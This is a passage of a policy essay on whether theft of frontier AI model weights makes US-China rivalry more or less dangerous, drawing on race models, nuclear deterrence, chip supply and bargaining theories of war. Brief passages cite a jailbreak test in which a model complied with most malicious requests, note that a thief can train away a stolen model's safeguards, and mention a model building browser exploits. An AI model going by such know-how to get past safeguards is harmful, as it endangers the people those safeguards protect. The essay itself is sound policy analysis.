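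State control isn't necessarily bad for safety, either. Harris and Harris want any national project to be able to halt development if superintelligence looks too hard to control. Secrecy could make it harder for outsiders to spot dangers, but Toner observes that the information they most need, such as the results of safety tests, overlaps very little with what a thief wants. Tight security also slows the research it protects, which is a more awkward problem. Aschenbrenner argues that keeping a lead is well worth a 10% slowdown, which would amount to only about five weeks over a year. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that security good enough to stop theft by states would slow safety research "a lot". If so, the security would use up some of the safety margin it is meant to protect.

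The claim that militaries will adopt AI before testing it properly is mostly conjecture. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles, and expects that a state could field some new capabilities within weeks. This is evidence of speed, but not that anyone skipped tests or that theft was the reason. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race would speed up the automation of warfare and might tempt weaker states to automate decisions about nuclear launches. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent, but note that several nations have recently given assurances against such automation. Expected theft could add to the pressure to deploy quickly, because a military would have little time to benefit from a model it expects its rival to have soon.

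Retaliation is the most speculative part of this case. Harris and Harris discuss planting hidden flaws in Chinese models and admit that this could set off runaway escalation. They think mutual sabotage is more likely than open war. Ding's conviction and a joint advisory on distillation from three security agencies, the publicly known American responses, have been much milder. Covert sabotage might never become public, though, and nobody has yet had to respond to a proven theft of frontier weights.

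Harris and Harris also describe how theft could lead to an attack by the thief. In their scenario, an American laboratory gets close to superintelligence, Chinese agents steal what they need to reproduce its progress, and China then secretly sabotages the laboratory while Chinese companies complete the work. Some of the security specialists they interviewed, including former officers of the National Security Agency, consider theft followed by sabotage the most likely outcome if nothing changes. The scenario contradicts the idea that theft substitutes for force. A fast follower has good reason to leave the American project alone while it means to keep copying, but loses that reason once it thinks one last copy is enough to win. The scenario is only a forecast, as is *AI 2027*, a fictional account of the near future that some writers use to illustrate how leaked weights could wipe out a safety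 advantage.

*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that treating AI as a matter of national security makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner forecasts more likely. If American officials prepare for an all-out race because they expect one, their Chinese counterparts may see the preparations and do the same. Even if the laboratories are insecure, this suggests that how officials talk about theft could affect how much harm the expectation of it does.

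### What a secure leader would do with the time

The race model assumes that once the leader is far enough ahead to win, it spends the rest of that lead on safety, because the model includes no other use for it. This is a generous assumption, since a real government could spend the same months on weapons or on holding back its rival.

The people who make the safety-margin argument also want a lead for other reasons. The first task in Harris and Harris's plan for a national project is to delay China's progress, and they want to extend the American lead "by any means necessary". Aschenbrenner expects AI secrets to underpin American economic and military predominance. Anthropic thinks a lead would help democracies get favourable terms from authoritarian states. A leader could pursue these aims and still be careful, but each leaves less of the lead for safety. These aims also give China more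 reason to fear a secure American project than the model's single measure of enmity suggests.

A secure lead could be dangerous even if the leader controlled its AI perfectly. Harris and Harris warn that a project with good enough security and control would leave a handful of people in charge of the most powerful technology ever made. Bostrom says a possible benefit of close competition is that one developer is less likely to monopolize advanced AI. Whether theft is harmful overall therefore depends partly on whether one fears careless AI development more than concentrated power.

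America's lead over China also doesn't give any one American company the same lead, because the companies are racing each other. Aschenbrenner notes that a slowdown for the sake of security could be worth it for the country and still ruin a laboratory that slowed down alone. The same is true of time spent on testing. Even if nobody could steal a model, an American company might be only weeks ahead of its nearest domestic competitor. For the national lead to provide time for safety work, the companies would have to agree to slow down together or the government would have to make them.

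### What the thief inherits

Developers usually train their models to refuse dangerous requests and to behave as intended, and stolen weights include the results of that training along with the model's capabilities. A thief might therefore end up with a safer AI than it would have built by itself in a hurry.

Indirect evidence suggests that home-built Chinese models are less safe. Anthropic cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8% for American models. According to an article in Just Security, Chinese laboratories that distil American models extract their capabilities without bearing the safety costs. Unlike a distilled model, a stolen copy comes with the original's safeguards.

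The inherited safeguards may not last, since the thief can train away the model's refusals and does not acquire the staff and monitoring systems the developer uses to catch bad behaviour. The copy would also contain any flaws the developer had missed. Bostrom makes this point about open development, where AIs copied from one template may all fail in the same way. The inherited safeguards would help least in Aschenbrenner's worst case, in which China uses a stolen model to build its successors as fast as possible. Those successors would be new systems, and their safety would depend on how much time China took to make them safe.

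### Whether the prize is still worth a race

If theft makes coming first less valuable, the leader has less reason to take risks for it. Abiri (2025) applies the same reasoning to regulation in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and argues that it makes no sense to give up safety rules for such a short-lived advantage.

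The race model can represent both this reply and the argument it answers. Theft shortens the lead, but a rival that expects to steal the winner's weights also minds losing less, which in the model means lower enmity. If theft halves both the lead, from 0.4 to 0.2, and the rival's enmity, from 0.5 to 0.25, the leader can keep its safety level at 0.8. Theft makes the race more dangerous only if it reduces the lead by a larger proportion than it reduces enmity.

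Timing probably decides which effect is larger. A rival that can keep stealing models year after year has little to fear from coming second, so it can let the leader take its time. But a rival that steals an automated researcher just before an intelligence explosion may not expect another chance to steal. The theft would give it a much better chance of winning, and it would still have as much to lose as before if it came second.

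## The case that theft changes little

A theft of model weights could cut a lead in AI by months without much changing what the United States and China can do to each other. Nuclear weapons limit what a lead is worth, AI improves in too many steps for any one model to be decisive, and a country short of chips cannot make full use of a model it steals. These are reasons to doubt that the balance between the two countries depends on who has the best AI, a view mostly shared by people who fear weight theft and people who see it as stabilizing.

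### Nuclear weapons and the value of a lead

Aschenbrenner claims in *The Free World Must Prevail*, another essay from *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage. Fearon responds to such claims in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that AI is very unlikely to undo the main effect of nuclear weapons, which was to let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army.

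Before nuclear weapons appeared in 1945, a country's safety depended on how its forces and economy compared with its rivals'. North Korea has 7% of America's population, a tiny economy and thousands fewer warheads, yet the United States cannot safely invade it or make it give up its weapons. Fearon concludes that even an enormous economic boom from AI would give America little new power over a nuclear-armed rival.

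He compares great-power war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger and more skilful side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares about the issue matters at least as much as how strong it is.

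A country could escape this situation only by destroying all its enemy's nuclear weapons in one strike or stopping every weapon the enemy launched. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same time. Suppose there are 300 targets and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. On average three would survive, and the attacker would have only about a 5% chance of destroying all 300. If the defender adds 2,700 decoys that the attacker cannot tell from the real weapons, the attacker has to hit 3,000 targets to do as well.

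This calculation assumes that each weapon survives or fails independently. A cyberattack on the command system might disable all of them at once, so Fearon wants nuclear states to air-gap their command systems (cut them off from outside networks) more rigorously than they do now. Even a successful cyberattack would probably work only temporarily, and the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender restored its communications.

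The defender can also make its behaviour unpredictable. If a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private, no AI can know the result until the order goes out. Missiles that change course at random pose a similar problem for missile defences. And even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb delivered by underwater drone or smuggled into a city years earlier. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because America withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

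Nobody could realistically test a disarming strike beforehand. An AI might put the chance of success at 95%, but without earlier strikes to check that estimate against, its owner could not tell whether it was reliable. Fearon also cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining all the sensor data needed to find the weapons may be beyond any computer. Missing information seems a firmer obstacle than computational difficulty, because people can be wrong about which calculations are too hard, but more computing power cannot reveal what no sensor picked up.

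If Fearon is right, theft also harms America less than it seems to, because America never had the power to conquer China and so can't lose it when someone copies its models.

The argument has limits. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, although he thinks nuclear weapons would hardly be the main worry in that case. He also allows that a lead in AI could help in a war over something less than a country's survival. For example, better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A stolen model could affect who wins such a war.

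### No single decisive model

A large lead is also less likely to appear suddenly if AI improves gradually. Michael Mazarr of RAND makes this case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, as an alternative to mutual assured AI malfunction, which he considers neither credible nor safe. He expects superintelligence to emerge "from a thousand incremental steps", probably over a longer period than some of its advocates suggest, and at different times in different fields. Some fields, such as biology and strategic decision-making, may be too complicated for greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains. In others, scientists will still have to validate discoveries and factories will have to make the products.

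Fearon makes a similar point about weapons. An AI might have a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, but somebody has to build the drones, and a military then has to make thousands of decisions about how to use them.

Mazarr's reasoning about breakthroughs also applies to thefts. Stolen weights give the thief one step in a long process, but not the steps that follow. They may contain the skill to design a weapon, but the thief still needs a factory to build it. Mazarr also expects progress to require a wider variety of training methods and more complex systems of linked chips, which would make a single model a smaller part of what a rival needs.

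Gradual progress can still include large jumps in one field. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models attack test computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says two American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen on long attacks in spring 2026. Anyone who stole either model that spring would have gained a real advantage in one militarily useful skill.

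A country that falls slightly further behind every month can eventually be as far behind as one that loses its position overnight, although it has more time to respond. Mazarr seems to accept this, since he wants America to keep investing so that it never falls decisively behind. He also concedes that his argument would fail if there were one profound threshold on the way to superintelligence.

### How short the measured leads are

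Researchers can estimate the American lead by measuring how long ago American models matched today's best Chinese ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. On 3 December 2026, the best of these was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November.

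The gap is wider in cyber capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, bases its estimate on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July, AISI had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Its latest tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest that the gap has stayed about the same.

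A thief has little to gain when the lead is this short. Suppose China needs three months to put a stolen model to use. If its own models are three months behind, they will have caught up with the stolen one by the time it is running. In cyber capability, where the gap is six or seven months, China would gain three or four months.

However, these figures cover only public models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. If an American company keeps its best model private for six months, its real lead is six months longer than the published scores suggest, and that model is also the one most worth stealing.

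Short gaps also don't prove that China would have kept up without copying. If distillation or undetected theft is part of the reason they are short, ending it might lengthen them.

### The same model on unequal fleets

Two countries with identical weights would not have equal power if one had many more chips. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim expected Chinese models to catch up with American ones but argued that America's much larger stock of AI chips would matter more. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains how China can have excellent models with fewer chips. Export controls can slow an AI industry more easily than they can stop a single training run, so a company may find enough chips to train one very good model but too few to serve everyone who wants to use it.

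Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions within three days because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026). Moonshot owned the weights but could not run enough copies to meet demand.

Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. That is a ratio of about seven to one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio at nine to one.

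To see what this means for a thief, take Parrack's ratio and imagine that America has 900,000 chips and China has 100,000. China steals the best American model, and each copy needs ten chips to run. (The numbers of chips are invented, and only the ratio matters.)

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Copies running at once | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Copies left after each country assigns 5,000 to AI research | 85,000 | 5,000 |

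China has to use half its copies to match an American research effort that uses less than 6% of America's. That leaves America with 17 times as many copies as China for its companies and armed forces.

China would also find it harder than the United States to improve the stolen model. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable AI. The speed advantage is smaller than the computing advantage because doubling researchers and experiments does not double the rate of progress. If American research were 1.9 times as fast, a Chinese laboratory that caught up through theft would be three months behind again after a little over six months, and nearly six months behind after a year. A single theft would therefore help for a while, but China would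 have to keep stealing to stay level.

China could reduce this disadvantage by pooling its chips. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that the computing power in a single project is what counts, and that America's chips are split among several companies. By its somewhat dated figures, Google had about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI had 5 to 10% and DeepSeek had barely 1%. If China put half of its current 10% share into one national project, that project would have about 5%, the low end of the range for OpenAI.

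China can also find chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Chinese customers will be renting foreign computing power equal to 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2027, up from one million in 2026. The rented computing power would help with ordinary work, but a spy service might hesitate to load stolen American weights onto a foreign company's machines. Smugglers bring in more chips, although Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, doubts that they bring in the millions needed to close much of the gap.

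In the longer run, China's best hope of narrowing the gap may be electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, report that its huge expansion of power generation could help. But electricity cannot make up for a lack of chips. Huawei already uses China's abundant energy to run one of the country's largest data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate from satellite images that it has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, and expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, think Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

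A shortage of chips matters less for tasks that need only a few copies of a model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by working backward from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Having nine times as many chips would not have let America prevent those attacks, though it could use its extra copies to find and fix flaws sooner. GLM-5.3 is free to download, so nobody needed to steal a model to build these attacks. Theft would matter more if a private model could do something much more dangerous just as cheaply.

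RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) describes the competition as a marathon to spread AI through the economy, rather than the sprint to invent AGI that many people picture. If that is right, stealing the newest model is a small part of the contest. America could still lose, because China might be better at putting AI to work and would then get more out of each copy it could run.

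### If AI speeds up its own research

The claim that theft changes little is weakest if AI takes over AI research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues see empirical support for rapid progress toward fully automated research. According to the Institute for Progress, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to prepare to control the pace of that progress through international coordination.

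Automated AI research could quickly turn a short lead into a large one. Suppose it lets America double the capability of its AI every month, while China, without it, doubles its own once a year. If they start level, after six months America's AI would be 64 times as capable as at the start and China's 1.4 times, making America's about 45 times as capable as China's.

Suppose China steals the automated researcher on the first day but, because it has fewer chips, progresses at Parrack's slower rate. China's capability doubles every 1.9 months and reaches about nine times its original level after six months. America's capability is then still seven times China's.

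No one measures capability on a scale this simple, and nobody knows how long doubling could continue. Still, the example suggests that theft would matter a great deal here, even though the shortage of chips would keep it from making the two sides equal. Mazarr's gradualism would be little reassurance, because many small steps would happen within a few months.

Fearon's argument might hold even in this case. He complains that if people can imagine AI having any power they like, they can always invent another threat, and sensible policy discussion becomes impossible. He therefore looks for limits on even a superintelligence, such as the laws of physics and missing information, which would apply however large the American advantage grew. But these limits don't guarantee that a particular country has hidden its weapons well or secured its command system, and the country would have only months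 to fix any weakness.

### What leaders believe

Mueller replies to this kind of reasoning that leaders act on what they believe, and they may wrongly believe that a lead is decisive. He argues that the AI race can cause a war only if something first makes leaders want to use force and they then decide that force is worth the risk. A false belief can make them want to use force as easily as a true one. If Chinese leaders think that America is about to gain the power to disarm them, they may attack to prevent it, even if Fearon is right that the power is out of reach.

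Nuclear deterrence may not stop sabotage, because the attack could be small. Mueller expects nuclear and conventional forces to discourage any strike large enough to cripple American AI. But he also thinks a limited or ambiguous attack below some threshold would carry little or no risk of nuclear retaliation. Some forms of sabotage require so few resources that a government might try them even with a poor chance of success. Fearon's argument is mainly about invasion and coercion, so it does not rule out small-scale sabotage.

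False beliefs could also make the leading country dangerous. Mueller notes that a country that already had AGI might attack its rivals to stop them from catching up. American officials who believed their lead was decisive might treat a theft as a catastrophe, even if China had too few chips to do much with the stolen weights.

There is some evidence that leaders do not see AI this way now. According to Mazarr, most reports on official Chinese thinking agree that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition and do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. He says that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. Mueller and three co-authors have written that AI probably won't cause the next big war.

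These beliefs could change, and a gradual transition would allow more time for that. Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of the collection that the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI when neither side knows what the other can do. Mazarr sees slow progress as stabilizing, but if Kreps is right, it also gives leaders more time to misjudge each other.

Expected theft may therefore affect leaders' decisions even if stolen weights add little to their countries' power. Chinese leaders who accepted Fearon's argument would not need American models to feel safe from conquest. Leaders who rejected it might feel safer if they expected to steal those models, even though the copies would add nothing to the security that China's nuclear weapons already provide.

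## Whether equal or unequal power keeps the peace

The argument that theft makes competition safer depends on rivals being less likely to fight when neither is far ahead. Scholars of international relations have disputed this for decades, and many believe that war is more likely under parity (roughly equal power) than under preponderance (the clear superiority of one side). If they are right, a theft that helps China catch up with the United States could make war more likely, even if it limits the American lead as the argument's defenders expect.

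### Why equals might restrain or tempt each other

Balance-of-power theory holds that equals restrain each other. A state sure to win a war can demand a great deal, but a state facing an equal will demand less because its rival might refuse and win. Much of the theory concerns how several powers of similar size can combine against any one that tries to dominate, which has little bearing on a contest between two countries. But Powell (1996) points out in *Stability and the Distribution of Power* that some supporters also applied the theory to pairs. Quincy Wright expected great instability between two states unless they were nearly equal or could not easily reach each other. John Mearsheimer thinks that a world with two great powers is more peaceful the more equal they are.

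A. F. K. Organski took the other side in a 1958 textbook, *World Politics*, which founded power-transition theory. He argued that a much stronger state "need not fight at all to get what it wants", and that a much weaker one would be foolish to try. War is most likely when a challenger draws level with the leading power, because each side then has a real chance of winning. The challenger must also be dissatisfied with the rules of trade, territory and rank, which the leading power usually shaped while the challenger was weak. That dissatisfaction gives it a motive to fight once it has the means. The United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century without a war. The theory's supporters explain this by saying that Americans, unlike Germans, were broadly content with the order Britain led.

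Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980), using data on the strongest powers since 1860. They found wars between these powers only when one was overtaking the other, although half of the overtakings did not lead to war. They had only about 20 cases, so chance could explain much of this pattern.

The two schools emphasize different effects of a state getting weaker. A weaker state is more willing to accept any particular demand, which makes war less likely. But its rival knows this and demands more, which makes war more likely. Powell built a model to find out which effect is larger.

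### Power compared with benefits

In Powell's model, two states share something valuable, such as territory, and take turns proposing a new division. A state that receives an offer can accept it, make a counteroffer or attack. The winner of a war takes everything, but both sides suffer losses from fighting.

Let *q* be one state's present share of the benefits and *p* its chance of winning a war, which is the model's measure of power. Let *c* be its cost of fighting, as a fraction of the value of everything in dispute. War is worth *p* − *c* to this state on average, so it prefers war to the present division if *p* − *c* is greater than *q*.

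If each state knew the other's cost of fighting, they would never fight, because the satisfied state would concede just enough to make war pointless for the other. But each state knows only its own cost, so the satisfied state has to guess how much to concede. It may give up more than it needed to, or so little that the other state goes to war. Powell works through a case in which each state thinks the other's cost is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1.

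If a state has 30% of the power and 30% of the benefits, it can expect war to bring it 30% of the benefits minus its losses from fighting, which is no better than what it already has. Its rival, with 70% of each, has nothing to gain from war either. The risk of war is therefore zero, even though one side is more than twice as strong as the other.

Suppose the weaker state's power rises to 50% while its benefits stay at 30%. If its rival concedes nothing, the weaker state will attack whenever its own cost of war is below 0.2, which is a 20% chance. The rival can reduce this risk by offering more, but that is worthwhile only if war would hurt it badly, with a cost above 0.6. A rival whose cost is 0.8, for example, offers 40% of the benefits instead of 30%, which cuts the risk to 10%. Averaged over all the costs the rival might have, the chance of war is 16%.

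The general formula is

chance of war = gap − gap²,

where the gap is the difference between a state's share of power and its share of benefits. The formula applies to gaps of up to 0.5, and beyond that the chance stays at 25%.

In this model, peace depends on how closely the division of benefits matches the division of power, so neither school is right. Equal power is safest only when the benefits are also divided equally, and unequal power is safe if the stronger side already has a correspondingly large share. The danger is greatest when a very strong state has a very small share.

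Powell warns that the exact percentages depend on the assumed range of costs. The central result, that the risk of war is lowest when power matches benefits, holds for any beliefs about costs, as long as neither state enjoys taking risks for their own sake. Powell also shows that a small mismatch creates no risk if the costs of war are certain to be high. In the example above, if both sides knew that fighting would cost each of them at least 0.2, the 20-point gap would carry no risk.

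The United States and China would each lose far more in an all-out nuclear war than they could gain, so on Powell's reasoning no mismatch would lead either to choose one deliberately. A mismatch is more likely to matter for small-scale sabotage, which Mueller argues nuclear weapons may not deter.

### What the statistics show

The historical evidence does not settle the dispute. Powell lists studies that found parity safer, studies that found preponderance safer, and others that found no significant relation. One study found parity safer in the nineteenth century and more dangerous in the twentieth. Another found that both parity and preponderance were safer than the conditions in between.

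In *Dangerous Dyads*, Bremer (1992) examined every pair of states from 1816 to 1965 and tested whether seven characteristics went with the outbreak of war: the states were close together, similar in power, allied, undemocratic, economically advanced or heavily armed, or at least one was a major power. When he tested each characteristic separately, wars were generally more common between states of similar power, as power-transition theory predicts.

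Power mattered less when Bremer considered all the characteristics together. Sharing a border ranked first among the conditions that made a pair of states prone to war, followed by the absence of an alliance, of a more advanced economy and of democracy. The absence of an overwhelmingly stronger state ranked fifth out of six. The ranking does not measure how much more often pairs without one fought. Wars are also so rare that even a large relative increase would leave a small risk in any given year.

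Bremer's more dangerous group includes every pair of countries in which neither has overwhelming preponderance, not just pairs near parity. Even a country with twice its rival's power does not have overwhelming preponderance. By most ordinary measures, the United States and China are already in this group, so a theft that trimmed the American lead in AI would not move them into it. Most of the period Bremer studied came before nuclear weapons, and the rest includes only their first two decades.

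Powell suggests that the studies disagree partly because most of them leave out how benefits are divided. If strong states usually have large shares of the benefits, a study that measures only power may attribute peace to preponderance when it comes from the match between power and benefits. Neighbouring states may also have been similar in strength since they were founded, so a link between parity and war could be due to new states' border disputes rather than to parity.

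Reed, Clark and colleagues did include benefits in a 2008 study. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) repeated that study with a better measure of power and found instead that conflict was always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits had a preponderance of power, as Powell's model predicts. This is the most useful statistical result for judging weight theft, but it depends on measuring benefits, and Powell knew of no adequate way to measure how much a state values the existing order.

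Power is hard to measure. Researchers usually start with the Composite Index of National Capability, which combines a country's shares of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. The standard measure of two countries' relative military power is the capability ratio, which compares their scores on this index. Carroll and Kenkel found that the ratio was barely better than random guessing at predicting who would prevail in a military dispute. They got far better predictions from the same data with machine learning, so the problem was partly how researchers had combined the numbers.

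The index has put China well ahead of the United States for about two decades, which few people would accept as a description of their relative power. The political scientist Michael Beckley, in a 2018 article excerpted in National Affairs' *World order*, argues that such totals exaggerate the strength of poor, populous countries because they ignore what those countries must spend on feeding, policing and protecting their own people. Beckley's measure subtracts these costs and better predicts the outcomes of great-power wars and disputes over the past 200 years.

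*Deficiency of Disparity*, an article published by Marine Corps University, similarly criticizes power-transition theory. It uses cases including the Russo-Japanese War and the wars in Afghanistan and Ukraine to argue that broad totals leave out factors that decide particular conflicts, such as military doctrine, readiness and the ability to get forces to the battlefield. The totals also leave out software, so neither country's score on the index would change if China copied every American AI model.

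### What a stolen model makes equal

Stealing the weights would still leave China short of chips, and it would not supply ships, trained officers or allies. China would not gain the prestige of having invented the model, and it could not boast of having the model without revealing the theft.

*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) argues that AI should be treated as a change in the sources of national power, not as a single capability. Power-transition theorists traditionally trace power to population, the economy and a government's political capacity, and AI could affect all three. In *AI and International Security*, OpenAI's Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security leaders and took a similarly broad view, dividing AI's effects among military force and deterrence, the resources behind national power, and a state's ability to understand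 and adapt to events. If most of AI's value comes through such channels, a stolen model would raise China's power only as fast as Chinese companies, ministries and armed forces learned to use it.

Whether that rise is stabilizing depends on where the two countries start. Suppose China has 40% of the power and 40% of the benefits, so that in Powell's model neither side wants to fight. An American breakthrough in AI then cuts China's share of power to 25%. The United States now has 75% of the power but only 60% of the benefits, which gives it a reason to demand more. The table shows what theft might do next. The shares are invented, and the percentages use Powell's formula with its original range of costs, so only the comparison between rows matters.

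| Situation | China's share of power | China's share of benefits | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the breakthrough | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| After the breakthrough | 25% | 40% | 13% |
| Theft restores part of China's power | 35% | 40% | 5% |
| Theft brings China to parity | 50% | 40% | 9% |

A theft that partly undoes the breakthrough makes war less likely because it brings power back toward the existing division of benefits. This supports the stabilizing argument, though not for the usual reason. If the theft goes further and produces exact parity, the risk rises again, because China's share of power then exceeds its share of the benefits.

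It is hard to tell which of these situations the United States and China are in. In Powell's model, a state is dissatisfied only if war would bring it more than the present arrangement, after subtracting the costs of fighting. The Chinese government plainly wants more than it has, including control of Taiwan, but every state in the model wants a larger share. If China is already close to being dissatisfied in Powell's sense, a theft that made it stronger could lead it to prefer war. If American AI is making the United States confident enough to press China for concessions, the same theft might make Washington more cautious.

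The stabilizing argument therefore holds only if the cap on the American lead leaves China strong enough to resist new American demands but not so strong that it starts making its own. No one could design a policy toward theft that precisely, because weights cannot be stolen in measured amounts and neither government knows how much power a given model will add.

### Where AI does not fit the theories

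Powell's model keeps power fixed while the states bargain, so it compares different balances of power but leaves out how quickly one replaces another. It also assumes that a settlement does not change the balance. That is reasonable for a dispute over fishing, but not for one over territory with a strategic port. James Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1997) analyzes cases in which whatever a state gains also makes it stronger in later bargaining.

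AI looks like such a case. The state in the earlier example has 50% of the power and 30% of the benefits, a mismatch of 20 points. If its rival gives it access to fishing grounds worth another 10% of the benefits, the mismatch falls to 10 points. If the rival instead gives it a supply of AI chips that is worth the same 10% but also raises its power by 10 points, the mismatch stays at 20 points, and the state has as much reason as before to ask for more. A concession that raised the state's power by more than its benefits would widen the mismatch.

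Theft also differs from the bargaining in Powell's model because the thief does not make an offer and wait for an answer. An earlier model by Fearon, which Powell discusses, may fit better. In it, one state changes the situation without asking, and the other must accept the change or go to war. The probability of war does not depend on the balance of power, because a state takes more from a weaker rival and less from a stronger one, so the rival is about equally likely to fight back in either case. If AI competition mostly consists of such moves, parity may matter less than how much each side dares to take.

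The assumption that both states agree on who is stronger is also questionable. Rendall and colleagues note that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, so two governments could each enter a war expecting to win. Powell shows that wars can happen even without such disagreement, but disagreement would add to the danger whether or not the states' real power was equal.

All these theories are about war, and they offer no guidance on reckless racing.

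## Whether sudden shifts in power from theft invite preventive war

A state that expects to be weaker next year may go to war this year, even if it has no complaint about the present. Theft could create this motive by shifting the balance of power within weeks. Powell's model of power and benefits leaves this motive out.

### Why the rising state cannot buy peace

War wastes lives and money, so two states that agree on how a war would probably end should both prefer to settle on similar terms without fighting. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that one reason they sometimes fail to is the commitment problem. A state that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise not to use that strength, so its rival may fight now, while its chances are still good.

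A declining state may start a preventive war because, in Fearon's words, it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown stronger. This can happen even if the declining state doesn't expect an attack and neither side is greedy or mistaken about the other.

Fearon's main example is 1914, when German leaders were watching Russia's army grow. Russia might have liked to promise that it would never push Austria too hard in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have had good reason to push anyway, and nobody could have held it to its word. Fear of that future made German leaders more willing to risk a war, though Fearon doesn't think it produced the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way.

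Powell's general rule in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) is that bargaining breaks down when one side's power is about to grow by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. A slow shift is safer than a fast one of the same size, because the rising state can make concessions along the way.

### How large a shift is enough

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 each year. Let *d* be the discount factor, which is how much 1 received next year is worth today. The declining state would win a war now with probability *p*, but next year its chance of winning will fall by *s* and stay there. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize for good, and war costs the declining state *c* every year from then on.

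If *d* = 0.9, *p* = 0.7 and *c* = 0.1, war now is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 a year on average. At this discount factor, an endless yearly income is worth ten times its annual amount, so war is worth 6 in total.

The rising state can offer at most this year's entire prize, worth 1, to prevent a war. From next year it will be stronger and will concede only enough to keep its rival from fighting then, which is 0.6 − *s* a year. If *s* is 0.1, those later years are worth 5 when they begin and 4.5 today. Peace is therefore worth 5.5 to the declining state, which does better by fighting. If *s* is 0.03, peace is worth 6.13 and there is no war.

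In general, the declining state fights if

*s* > ((1 − *d*) ÷ *d*) × (1 − *p* + *c*).

With these numbers, the threshold is about 4.4 percentage points. Fearon counts the cost of war once instead of every year, which lowers the threshold to about 3.4 points. The table shows how the threshold changes with patience and the cost of war when *p* stays at 0.7.

| Discount factor | Cost of war 0.1 | Cost of war 0.3 | Cost of war 0.5 |
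|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 points | 15 points | No shift is enough |
| 0.9 | 4.4 points | 6.7 points | 8.9 points |
| 0.99 | 0.4 points | 0.6 points | 0.8 points |

Patience makes war more likely. The rising state can offer a generous settlement for only one year, while the declining state's loss of power is permanent, and a more patient state gives that future loss more weight. A faster shift also makes war more likely, because it leaves less time for concessions. If the same shift arrives in three months instead of a year, the threshold drops from 4.4 points to about 1.1.

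The cost of war has a modest effect until it becomes very high. At a discount factor of 0.9, a state with a 70% chance of winning never fights if war would cost it more than 0.6 a year, however far its power is about to fall. An all-out nuclear war would surely cost more than that, unless the state thought its survival was already at stake. The formula is therefore more useful for analyzing limited attacks.

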